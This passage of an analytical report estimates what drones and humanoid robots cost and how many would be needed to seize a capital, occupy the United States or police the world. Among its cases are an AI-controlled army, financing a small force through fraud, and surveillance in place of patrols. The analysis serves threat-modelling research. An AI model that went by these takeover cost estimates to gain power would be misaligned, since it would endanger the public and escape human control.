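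Parts probably explain much of the cost difference. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones from cheap, mass-produced Chinese components, which American law forbids the US military to use. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that motors, batteries, sensors, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems from permitted suppliers are scarce. Chinese firms also make 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, so even motors made in America may depend on China. Roblin thinks American unit costs are approaching those in Russia and Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold difference.

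A military drone must also work when an enemy is jamming radio signals. The highest-scoring drone in the Pentagon's first contest this year was the Shrike 10 Fiber, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. It trails a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signals, so a jammer can't block them. The second contest added continuous electronic warfare, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II*. Protection against jamming helps explain why a military drone costs more than a hobbyist's. It explains less well the price gap between American and Ukrainian drones, because Ukraine's drones also face jamming every day.

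Testing costs more per drone when orders are small. Each company in the second contest's qualifying round brought 20 drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*, those that went through had to deliver another 120 with weapons fitted. At $5,000 each, the 140 drones would be worth $700,000. That adds $88 per drone to an order of 8,000, and $467 per drone to an order of 1,500, the smallest in the first round. A whole Ukrainian FPV drone costs about $467.

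Procurement rules make weapons slower to develop and more expensive. Ruzic says Western defence programmes typically take 5 to 10 years to go from concept to deployment, because officials fix the requirements early and then want extensive testing, formal certification and several reviews. He thinks this produces excellent machines in small numbers at high prices. Slow procurement explains the price of a Reaper better than the price of an FPV drone, because the Pentagon now buys FPV drones through contests that take about six months.

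Ruzic and Roblin don't say how many dollars each cause adds to the price. But a buyer willing to break the law could use Chinese parts and skip certification, and might pay close to the Ukrainian price. The buyer would still need protection against jamming and would have to get explosives without anyone noticing.

### What the Pentagon's drone programmes have bought

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which began under President Biden, aimed to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat, mainly for use in the Pacific. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since absorbed it (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal revealed a string of test failures (DroneXL, 2026). Replicator is a poor guide to prices because "thousands" is imprecise and different kinds of drone cost very different amounts.

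Drone Dominance, the programme behind this year's contests, is more useful because it buys one kind of weapon and officials have announced both the budget and the quantities. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the December 2025 plan, and the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gives the revised totals. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* gives the value of the second phase.

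| Plan or order | Money | Drones | Money per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, December 2025 plan | $1 billion | About 340,000 | About $2,900 |
| First phase, December 2025 plan | $150 million | 30,000 | $5,000 |
| Second phase, 2026 | $300 million | 60,000 | $5,000 |
| Whole programme, June 2026 description | $1.1 billion | More than 200,000 | Less than $5,500 |

The Pentagon originally wanted the price to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 by the last of four phases. By June 2026, that target had risen to about $3,000. The price in the second phase works out to $5,000, the same as in the first.

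Orders won by Neros Technologies, a Californian startup, provide a rough check on the price per drone. They are worth about $100 million, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). Its orders in the two contests, including a bonus for early delivery, total 18,400 drones. If the $100 million covers only those drones, each costs about $5,400.

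If the Pentagon spent the remaining $650 million at $3,000 a drone, it would have about 307,000 in all. The director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit promised only "over 200,000" by January 2028 in testimony to the Senate (West, 2026). Officials may be cautious, or may expect to pay more than the target price.

Paying for drones hasn't guaranteed on-time delivery. The first contracts gave companies four and a half months to deliver everything. More than five months after the contest, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker, and only three of 11 companies had finished. Officials put the first order at 30,000, so the tracker may not include all of it. Roblin blames the shortage of permitted parts, not a lack of money.

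Ukraine buys drones on a much larger scale, and made nearly five million in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. If all of them were FPV drones, they would have cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion at Laird's prices, or $25 billion at the Pentagon's price. Ukraine spends roughly 30% of its defence budget on drones, according to the Hoover article, which again gives no source.

### The 2027 budget

The Pentagon's $53.6 billion drone request for 2027 looks like enough money for an enormous machine army, but less than a third of it would buy machines. The official breakdown is:

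| Part of the request | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed machines and incentives for industry to make them | $16.85 billion | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | $14.40 billion | 27% |
| Logistics | $13.53 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.50 billion | 8% |
| Personnel, exercises, integration and upkeep | $4.32 billion | 8% |

If FPV drones cost $5,000 each, $16.85 billion would buy about 3.4 million of them. That fits Hegseth's talk, quoted by Oliverio, of reaching "into the millions", but the money also has to cover larger aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles.

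According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), another $20.6 billion would go to other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including the uncrewed jets and a refuelling drone for the Navy. This would bring the total to just over $74 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives slightly higher figures, including $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

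The roughly $50 billion Hegseth sought in October is probably mostly the same money as the $53.6 billion, although Oliverio reports that the two are separate. The official overview lists the $53.6 billion as mandatory funding, which the Pentagon wants Congress to approve through reconciliation, and Hegseth hopes to get his $50 billion the same way. Adding them together would probably make the planned force look about twice as large as it is.

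Congress may approve only a small part of the $53.6 billion, so the figure is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than of what it will own. The Senate committee's bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that Senator Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, says Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation.

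### What a unit price leaves out

The Pentagon's request gives a rough idea of the other costs. Excluding defence against enemy drones, it includes $1.33 for logistics, software and people for every dollar for machines and industry. At that ratio, a $5,000 drone would cost about $11,600 in total to buy and put into service. The ratio is only a guide, because some of the money pays for sites and software that the Pentagon could use for years.

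Much of the logistics money would pay for leased sites and thousands of container platforms that commercial carriers can move. A coup group in a single city would need far less of this than an army preparing to fight across the Pacific, but it would still need somewhere to charge, store and load its machines.

Basic pilot training is cheap. In the Pentagon's first contest, military operators flew the drones after two hours of training. But a drone force needs more than pilots. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), argues that the Pentagon must also change its training, personnel, facilities and doctrine. The Army has created a robotics speciality for warrant officers, who are experienced technical specialists. They will stay in robotics and teach other soldiers.

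Spares and repair crews can add a lot to the price of larger machines. The Pentagon wants $3 billion for initial spares, repair depots and related work across the F-35 fleet, on top of the $6.7 billion for extra F-35s. The running cost of FPV drones is mostly replacements. A pilot who used up one drone a day would need $1.8 million of drones a year at the American price, or about $164,000 at $450 each.

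A weapon that misses also raises the cost of each hit:

Cost per hit = price of one weapon ÷ share that hit

Russia claims that 77.7% of its Lancets hit their targets, according to Ruzic. At $30,000 to $35,000 per Lancet, each hit would cost $39,000 to $45,000. If the true rate is half that, each hit costs $77,000 to $90,000. The Lancet also needs its target found first. In a January 2026 strike, a separate reconnaissance drone found the target and sent back the coordinates.

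Communications can be very cheap if someone else has built the network. In June 2025, Ukraine's security services hid 117 drones in commercial trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at bomber bases. According to Laird, they controlled the drones over existing mobile phone networks. Plotters could use the phone network in their own capital the same way until the government or a phone company switched it off.

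### The cost of a soldier

The Department of the Air Force budgeted $44.5 billion for personnel in fiscal year 2026 and planned for 321,500 active members. That is about $138,000 a person, or somewhat less if the total includes reservists' pay.

The Air Force figure can be checked against the Senate bill, which provides $202.9 billion for pay and benefits across all the armed forces in 2027. The United States has about 1.3 million full-time service members and nearly 800,000 part-time ones. Dividing by the full-time members alone gives $156,000 per person, while counting everyone gives about $98,000. The Air Force figure falls between the two. All three figures omit much of what a soldier costs, including barracks, equipment and part of the medical care.

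A $100,000 humanoid that lasts three years and needs a third of its price in maintenance each year, as Todd assumes, costs about $67,000 a year before electricity and control compute. That looks like half the price of a soldier. But a robot that needs a human operator also costs a share of that person's pay:

Yearly cost per robot = $67,000 + ($138,000 ÷ robots per operator)

With one operator for each robot, the cost per robot is $205,000 a year, well above the soldier's. With one operator for two robots, it is $136,000, about the same as the soldier's, and with one for ten, it falls to about $81,000. These figures assume that the robot and its operator work the same hours and that the robot can do everything the soldier did. Robots can't do that yet, so an army of humanoids would either cost more than these figures or do less than the soldiers it replaced.

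### How much the machines do for themselves

Most of the prices above are for machines that people still steer or supervise. An operator has to select the target for the drone that won Neros its largest order, but the drone can then fly itself there, which helps if jamming cuts the radio link during the final approach. Ukraine's Saker Scout is slightly more autonomous. It can recognise 64 kinds of military equipment and continue an attack after losing contact, according to Vision of Humanity.

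This limited autonomy seems to add little to the price. The Pentagon's second order, which includes the Neros drone with terminal guidance, still averages $5,000 a drone. Russia also loses a computer with every Lancet it uses. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia has fielded more autonomous drones, which identify targets without a human operator. Even if those drones work reliably, finding a vehicle to hit is much easier than deciding which people to stop in a crowded street.

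Laird thinks full autonomy distracts armies from machines they could use now. He favours drones that share sensing, navigation and targeting with each other while a person directs them. The $4.5 billion for software in the Pentagon's request would go towards this kind of coordination. Each person could then direct more machines, but the Pentagon would still need people.

In one demonstration, a single operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. If that worked in combat, an operator paid $138,000 a year would add less than $700 a year to the cost of each drone, and plotters would need to win over only one person to control all 200.

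## How large a force would be needed and what it would cost

At $100,000 each, $100 million would buy 1,000 machines, which might be enough to seize a capital. Occupying the United States could take nearly seven million machines, and policing the whole world 164 million. The last two figures use a military rule of thumb that an occupier needs 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. The evidence for the rule is weak, and if the true number is 10 or 40, the cost of occupying the United States changes by hundreds of billions of dollars.

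### Seizing a capital

Coup plotters don't need a force proportional to the population if most people stay at home and most soldiers stay in their barracks. If a few battalions are enough, the machines would cost less than almost any government spends on its armed forces in a year. Even Somalia spent $199 million in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026).

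The force would cost more if soldiers defended the capital. According to Small Wars Journal, US Army planners use a ratio of five attackers to one defender for an attack on a city. Against 2,000 defenders, the plotters would need 10,000 machines, at a cost of $1 billion, assuming each machine fought as well as a soldier. That many machines would be well over half of all the humanoids made in 2025.

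Keeping order after a takeover would require still more machines. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, warns that an intervening army loses its credibility unless it quickly brings the capital under visible control, so it needs large numbers from the start. At 20 machines per 1,000 residents, a city of one million would need 20,000 machines, which would cost $2 billion. Plotters would need far fewer if the existing police kept working under them.

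### Where 20 per 1,000 comes from

James Quinlivan, a researcher at RAND, argued that the size of an occupying force depends on a place's population and hardly at all on the number of rebels. Most of the force guards people and cuts rebels off from their supporters. A bridge needs a guard whether the district has 50 rebels or 500. He therefore compared past operations by their force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants.

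| Operation | Security forces | Population | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, from late 1945 | One constable per 450 people | – | 2.2 |
| United Nations mission in Cambodia | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian Punjab, 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

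For comparison, the United States had 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people at the time.

The 2006 US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual gives 20 to 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents as the usual recommendation, with 20 often treated as the minimum. Goode (2010), in *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency*, traces this range partly to Quinlivan's figures for Malaya and Northern Ireland and partly to the peacekeeping forces in Bosnia and Kosovo, which reached those levels.

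Quinlivan claimed much less for his numbers than later readers did. He wrote that his examples had "illustrated rather than proven" the point, and that the forces in them did not always succeed. He had only 13 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a study of seven military operations, also calls the assumptions behind the figure questionable. The count of soldiers is open to argument too. Including Malaya's Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active, would raise its force ratio from 20 to about 58.

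Goode mainly objects that the cases are too different to compare. The Germans had been soundly defeated and offered essentially no resistance, and peacekeepers often arrive with the consent of the people they police. At the other extreme, the forces under French command in Algeria reached nearly 60 per 1,000, and Russia had more than 150 per 1,000 in Chechnya in 2003. Peak numbers can also overstate the force needed, because armies often keep growing after they have largely beaten an insurgency.

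The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, tried to do better with 41 counterinsurgency campaigns. Kneece, in *Force Sizing For Stability Operations*, reports that a force ratio of 16 gave a 50% chance of success and a ratio of 40 gave a 75% chance. If the institute fitted an ordinary logistic curve, those two points are enough to reconstruct it:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.046 × (force ratio − 16)))

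At 20 troops per 1,000, the chance of success is about 55%, which is poor odds for something so expensive. At 50, it is about 83%. The same curve gives a 32% chance with no troops, so it is unreliable for very small forces.

The institute also counted an operation as a success if the government's side avoided military defeat, even if the fighting was indecisive. That is a low standard for a human government. Goode points out that France won militarily in Algeria and still conceded independence. The standard might suit an AI better, because it would have no voters at home to tire of the war.

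A rival rule bases the size of the force on the number of rebels. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that outcomes closely tracked the number of soldiers per rebel. Governments with more than ten soldiers per rebel nearly always won. But Quinlivan quotes Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote about the war in Malaya and dismissed that kind of ratio as a dangerous illusion.

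The size and cost of an AI-controlled army depend heavily on which rule is used. If one American in 10,000 took up arms, ten machines for each of the 34,000 rebels would come to 340,000 machines, or $34 billion at $100,000 apiece. If two in 1,000 took up arms, the ten-to-one rule would require 6.8 million machines, the same number as the rule of 20 machines per 1,000 people. A ruler would save far more money by keeping people from joining a rebellion than by getting a discount on robots.

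### Occupying a country and policing the world

The basic sum is simple:

Machines needed = population × force ratio ÷ 1,000

At a force ratio of 20 machines per 1,000 people, controlling 340 million Americans would take 6.8 million machines, and controlling the world's 8.2 billion people would take 164 million. The yearly cost in the table assumes, as in the 1,000-machine example, that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price and that one machine in five is lost.

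| Price of one machine | United States: purchase | United States: each year | World: purchase | World: each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $680 billion | $363 billion | $16.4 trillion | $8.7 trillion |
| $35,000 | $238 billion | $127 billion | $5.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| $10,000 | $68 billion | $36 billion | $1.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

A Western humanoid robot now costs about $100,000 to build, and the parts for a Chinese-made one cost about $35,000. The $10,000 figure is a guess about future costs. None of these figures includes weapons.

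The table also leaves out control compute. At Todd's early figure of $10 an hour per machine, directing 6.8 million machines day and night would cost $596 billion a year, almost as much as buying them at the highest price. If the cost fell to a third of its previous level each year, as he expects, it would be $66 billion after two years. A buyer who ordered the machines before the cost fell might not be able to afford to run them.

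The same number of human soldiers would cost $938 billion a year, based on the US Air Force's cost of $138,000 each. That is nearly as much as the US spends on its entire military.

### Who could pay

The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, according to SIPRI, so the $680 billion force would cost 71% of that. It would cost two years of China's military spending and more than three and a half years of Russia's. At $10,000 a machine, the force would cost $68 billion, the same as France's military spending that year. Eight countries spent more.

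Most of those countries would have to defeat the American armed forces before an occupation could begin, and this sum doesn't cover the cost of doing so. The more relevant buyer is an American government that meant to rule by force, since it would start with control of the territory and has the largest military budget in the world. Its difficulty would be the yearly bill for maintenance and losses. At $363 billion, that bill is more than China's whole military budget of $336 billion, and the government would have to pay it from the economy it was occupying.

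Technology companies also have money on this scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Together they could buy the $680 billion force with one year's investment. The average for one company is $181 billion, which would not buy the force even at $35,000 a machine but is more than twice its cost at $10,000 a machine. That money is meant for data centres and other equipment, though, so a chief executive who spent it on robots would have to explain to shareholders why the data centres had not been built.

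In peacetime, no buyer could afford enough machines at $100,000 each to police the world. Buying them would take 5.7 years of the world's military spending, which was $2.887 trillion in 2025. Maintenance and losses would then cost three times that amount every year.

If the machines cost only $10,000 each, the world force would cost $1.6 trillion, about what the 32 members of NATO spent on their militaries in 2025. American military spending alone could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 if Congress accepts President Trump's budget proposal, according to Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion*. At that price, one very rich state could afford the force over a few years.

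A state at war can also spend far more than a state at peace. Ukraine spent 40% of its GDP on its military in 2025. SIPRI's figures imply an American GDP of about $31 trillion, so the same share would be over $12 trillion a year, enough to pay for the $16.4 trillion force in 16 months. But at the 2025 rate of production, building the force's 164 million humanoids would take more than 10,000 years.

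Plotters without the backing of a state or a giant company couldn't pay for an occupation at any of these prices, and neither could an AI acting alone. Even $36 billion a year in upkeep would be very hard to raise through front companies without anyone asking what it was for. But a force of 1,000 machines at $10,000 each would cost $10 million, which a successful fraud could cover.

### Changing one assumption at a time

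The basic sum treats a machine as equal to one soldier and assumes that no people help. A fuller version is:

N = (P × d ÷ 1,000) × (1 − a) ÷ (c × q)

N is the number of machines, P is the population, d is the force ratio, and a is the share of the force that human allies provide. One machine can cover c soldiers' shifts in a day, and q is its usefulness during a shift, where 1 means as useful as a soldier. The table changes one of these at a time for the United States, at $100,000 a machine.

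| Assumption | Machines | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sum | 6.8 million | $680 billion |
| Each machine covers three shifts a day | 2.3 million | $227 billion |
| Each machine is worth half a soldier | 13.6 million | $1.36 trillion |
| Human allies provide half the force | 3.4 million | $340 billion, plus wages |
| Surveillance cuts the force ratio to 4.1 | 1.4 million | $139 billion, plus surveillance |

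**Working around the clock.** The rule of 20 per 1,000 counts everyone in the force, including those asleep or off duty, so a machine that never sleeps could replace about three people. It could replace more in a foreign army, which also has to rotate its soldiers home. Quinlivan calculates that if a fifth of an army is deployed at any time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets 24 months between tours. Such an army would need 34 million soldiers to keep 6.8 million in America. But a robot that spent half its time charging would cover only a shift and a half a day, unless its owner could swap the batteries.

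If a robot is half as capable as a soldier, doubling the number of robots makes up for it only in work where numbers help, such as guarding a long fence. Two robots that can't tell a rebel from a shopkeeper can't replace one soldier who can. Quinlivan also notes that American troops in Somalia had extreme difficulty patrolling crowded settlements of flimsy shelters with no planned roads. A humanoid that struggles with everyday tasks would do worse there, and adding more might block the alleys.

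**Human allies.** Nearly two thirds of the force in Malaya were police and special constables rather than soldiers. Goode finds that a force can be smaller if more of it comes from the country itself. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* also concludes that foreign forces need a higher force ratio than domestic ones. A usurper from within the country might therefore need fewer machines than an AI that people saw as an invader.

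In a rich country, allies would cost more per year than the machines they replaced. At $138,000 each, 3.4 million allies would cost $469 billion a year, while maintenance and losses for the machines would cost $181 billion. Allies would bring local knowledge, but they could also refuse orders.

An AI that could track everyone through cameras and phone records might send machines only where it expected trouble, instead of patrolling everywhere. The force ratio might then fall to about 4.1 per 1,000. Goode reports this as McGrath's figure for police duties, based on police numbers in several large American cities. If surveillance cost $100 per person each year, an illustrative figure, it would add $34 billion a year.

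Nobody has shown that surveillance can do this against a population that resists. The low ratio in occupied Germany worked because the Germans had given up. Mistakes would also be a serious problem. If one American in 1,000 were a rebel and the surveillance system wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about ten innocent people for every rebel. Sending armed robots after all of them would take many more machines and probably create new rebels.

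The force ratio also depends on the ruler's strategy. Contrary to conventional wisdom, *Tailored Force Requirements* finds that foreign forces need fewer troops when they try to win people over than when they rely on coercion. An AI that ruled mainly by fear might therefore need more than 20 machines per 1,000 people, unless surveillance reduced the number required.

### Earlier estimates

The few published estimates of what a robotic force of this size would cost are rough. In an early online argument about robot armies and tyranny, one participant started from the 120 million Americans then fit for military service, the largest number who might defend the country, and later asked how long the government would need to build 100 million killer robots. Another participant replied that it never would, because maintenance of even $6,000 a year per robot would use up the entire military budget.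 This participant thought the real figure was probably about 1,000 times higher, based on a comparison with the MQ-1 Predator, a large drone flown by pilots on the ground.

That implies $600 trillion a year, about 2,600 times the $227 billion that maintaining 6.8 million humanoids would cost. Two assumptions explain the whole gap. The online estimate has nearly 15 times as many machines, because it matches robots to everyone who could fight instead of using a force ratio. It also assumes each machine costs $6 million a year to run, 180 times the yearly cost of a $100,000 humanoid.

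The Predator drone is a poor model for a robot guard because it needs too many people to be much use for replacing soldiers, even if it can fly itself. According to an Air Force figure quoted in the same discussion, it took about 168 people to keep one in the air for 24 hours. At that rate, 100 million Predators would need 16.8 billion people, about twice the world's population.

Even so, the sceptic is right that the government could not afford such an army at today's prices. Maintaining 100 million humanoids at $33,000 a year each would cost $3.3 trillion a year, more than the world spends on its armed forces. If each humanoid cost $10,000 to buy, maintenance would fall to $333 billion a year, about a third of American military spending, and the sceptic's claim would no longer hold.

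The participants also disagreed about how many workers the army would need. One guessed that building it would take as many people as Microsoft and Boeing employed together, then doubled that number to cover maintenance and supply, which came to roughly one in 200 of those fit for service. Another estimated the wages at $150 billion a year, but applied the one-in-200 ratio to the whole population. The original guess implies about 600,000 workers and $60 billion a year, and neither estimate is based on a study of a robot factory.

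The Institute for Defense Analyses used much better data, but it was estimating the size of human forces. Kneece describes projections for operations in 54 countries, which varied by a factor of two or more depending on the method. On mid-range estimates, American ground forces could sustain an operation in most of the countries but not in several of the most populous. Machines could ease the shortage of soldiers, but they wouldn't make the projections more precise. If the estimate were off by a factor of two in either direction, the $680 billion force could cost anywhere from $340 billion to $1.36 trillion.

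The lowest price in this literature is for killing people rather than governing them. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity* lists drones costing less than $1 each among the conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk. One drone for every person on Earth would cost $8.2 billion at $1 each, or about $3.7 trillion at the $450 that Ukraine pays for an FPV drone. Even the larger sum is less than a quarter of what the world force of $100,000 humanoids would cost. But a drone that explodes can be used only once, so it can't go on to guard infrastructure such as power stations.

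## How fast robot production could grow and prices fall

The world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so a government with $680 billion could not buy the 6.8 million estimated to be needed to occupy the United States. The wait would depend on how fast factories and their suppliers can grow. Published estimates of world production a few years from now range from half a million to a billion humanoids a year.

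### Output so far

In an April 2026 study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output had been doubling.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
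| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They don't trust the six-month figure for humanoids. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity rather than for work. Quadrupeds already do inspection and security jobs, so their trend is more reliable. If every trend continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 312 million drones. (These look like totals of machines in existence. Yearly drone output, doubling every 33 months, would reach only about 73 million by then.)

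Growth in humanoid robot shipments has slowed only a little in 2026. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year and expects over 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Shipments totaled 16,000 in 2025, so the forecast implies a doubling time of a little over seven months. Makers shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), so the forecast looks achievable.

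Other counts differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a rival firm's figure of 19,100 for the first half of the year, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of another Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000, without explaining how the body counted them. Even one company's output depends on the definition. In 2025, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. These differences matter less than they seem to, because a factor of two is only seven months' growth at the present pace.

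### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became good enough for most manual work and buyers suddenly wanted as many as they could get. They compare six earlier surges in production. The figures below give each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
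| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The speed-up estimate of 1.4 to 2.2 comes from the cases judged most comparable, which exclude the fastest (rubber) and the slowest (FPV drones). The drone figures are also odd, because an industry that went from small workshops to more than two million drones a year must have grown faster than 32% a year at some point.

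A speed-up changes the doubling time as follows:

Doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth × speed-up)

Output of quadruped robots now grows 2.3-fold a year. A 1.4-fold speed-up would raise that to 3.2-fold, doubling output every seven months, and a 2.2-fold speed-up would raise it to fivefold, doubling output every five months. Denain and Rivière expect output of drones and other established types to double every 10 to 16 months.

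They aren't sure whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could replace manual workers might be worth far more to buyers than tanks were, so companies could raise more money and try harder to remove obstacles. But a government at war can order a whole industry to change what it makes.

### Factories and gearboxes

The first delay in expanding robot production is preparing the factories, and more money can't shorten it much. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière treat it as one of the best guides to how quickly China could set up robot production. Ford took eight to ten months to refit its Louisville plant for electric cars.

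A new Western plant usually takes two years or more, but Tesla may get its dedicated robot factory in Texas running sooner. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla began work in late March 2026 and had most of the main steel frame up by September. *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that the company expects production to start around the summer of 2027. That would be about 15 months after work began.

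The next limit is the reducer, the precision gearbox between a robot's motor and its joint. A motor spins fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The supply of any part sets a ceiling on output:

Humanoids per year = world supply of the part ÷ number in each humanoid

Planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints such as the thigh. The world makes about 3 million a year, and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Each humanoid also needs four reducers of another type, common in elbows, and the world supply of 2 million a year is enough for the same number of robots. The next tightest limits are torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position in the joints, with enough of each for 1.25 million humanoids a year. There are enough servo motors for about 4.5 million.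 Cameras, bearings and batteries are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect their markets.

The true ceiling on robot production must be lower, because industrial arms and other machines also need reducers. It also depends on how complex the robots' hands are. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the ceiling to about 170,000 robots a year. Guard duty doesn't require such hands, but repairing other robots might, so an army that maintained itself could take much longer to build than one that relied on human mechanics.

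Reducer makers can expand faster than chipmakers because they don't need clean rooms and work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output at least to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) reports that China's market for harmonic reducers, the compact type used in wrists and fingers, was worth 3.8 billion yuan in 2025, and that analysts expect 4.8 billion in 2026. If that 26% growth continued, sales revenue would double by 2028 and reach 3.2 times its 2025 level by 2030, roughly in line with the slower forecast. The number of reducers sold would grow faster than revenue if prices fell.

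Politics can also cut off the supply of a mass-produced part. Tesla's robot programme faces limits on rare-earth magnets from China, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

### What the world could make by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume the world is by then making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. If wartime growth rates were the only limit, humanoid production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates are lower because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for more reducers.

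| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | – |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These estimates assume that people run the factories, so they leave out the industrial explosion that Binder and others expect from robots building robots. Denain and Rivière think this process would matter a great deal, but only once many capable robots were already at work.

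If each robot lasts three years, as Todd assumes, an army of 6.8 million humanoids could not be built at the present ceiling of 500,000 a year. Making that many would take 13.6 years, and the early ones would wear out long before then, so a buyer who took every humanoid produced would never have more than 1.5 million at once. At 5 to 10 million a year, the same order would take between 8 and 16 months. Even at those rates, a force of 164 million machines to police the whole world could not be maintained, because replacing a third of them every year would take 55 million new ones.

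For now, factory output limits a large buyer more than money does. At $100,000 each, 500,000 humanoids would cost $50 billion, about 5% of what the United States spent on its military in 2025. If output reached 10 million a year at the same price, money would become the limit, because buying all of them would cost $1 trillion a year, more than the American military budget.

An American buyer is much further from that point than a Chinese one. Chinese makers accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, by the industry body's count. The US has restricted new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds, according to The Standard's *Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree prices IPO at 61 billion yuan valuation* (2026). Existing Unitree models keep their approvals, but the US could bar future ones.

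Drone production is far less limited. The world made 6.8 million drones about every five months in 2025, and Ukraine has shown that makers can expand without purpose-built factories. Somebody could get the drones needed to destroy things from the air this year, but would have to wait for enough gearboxes to be made before getting robots to guard doors and repair power lines.

### A billion robots from car plants

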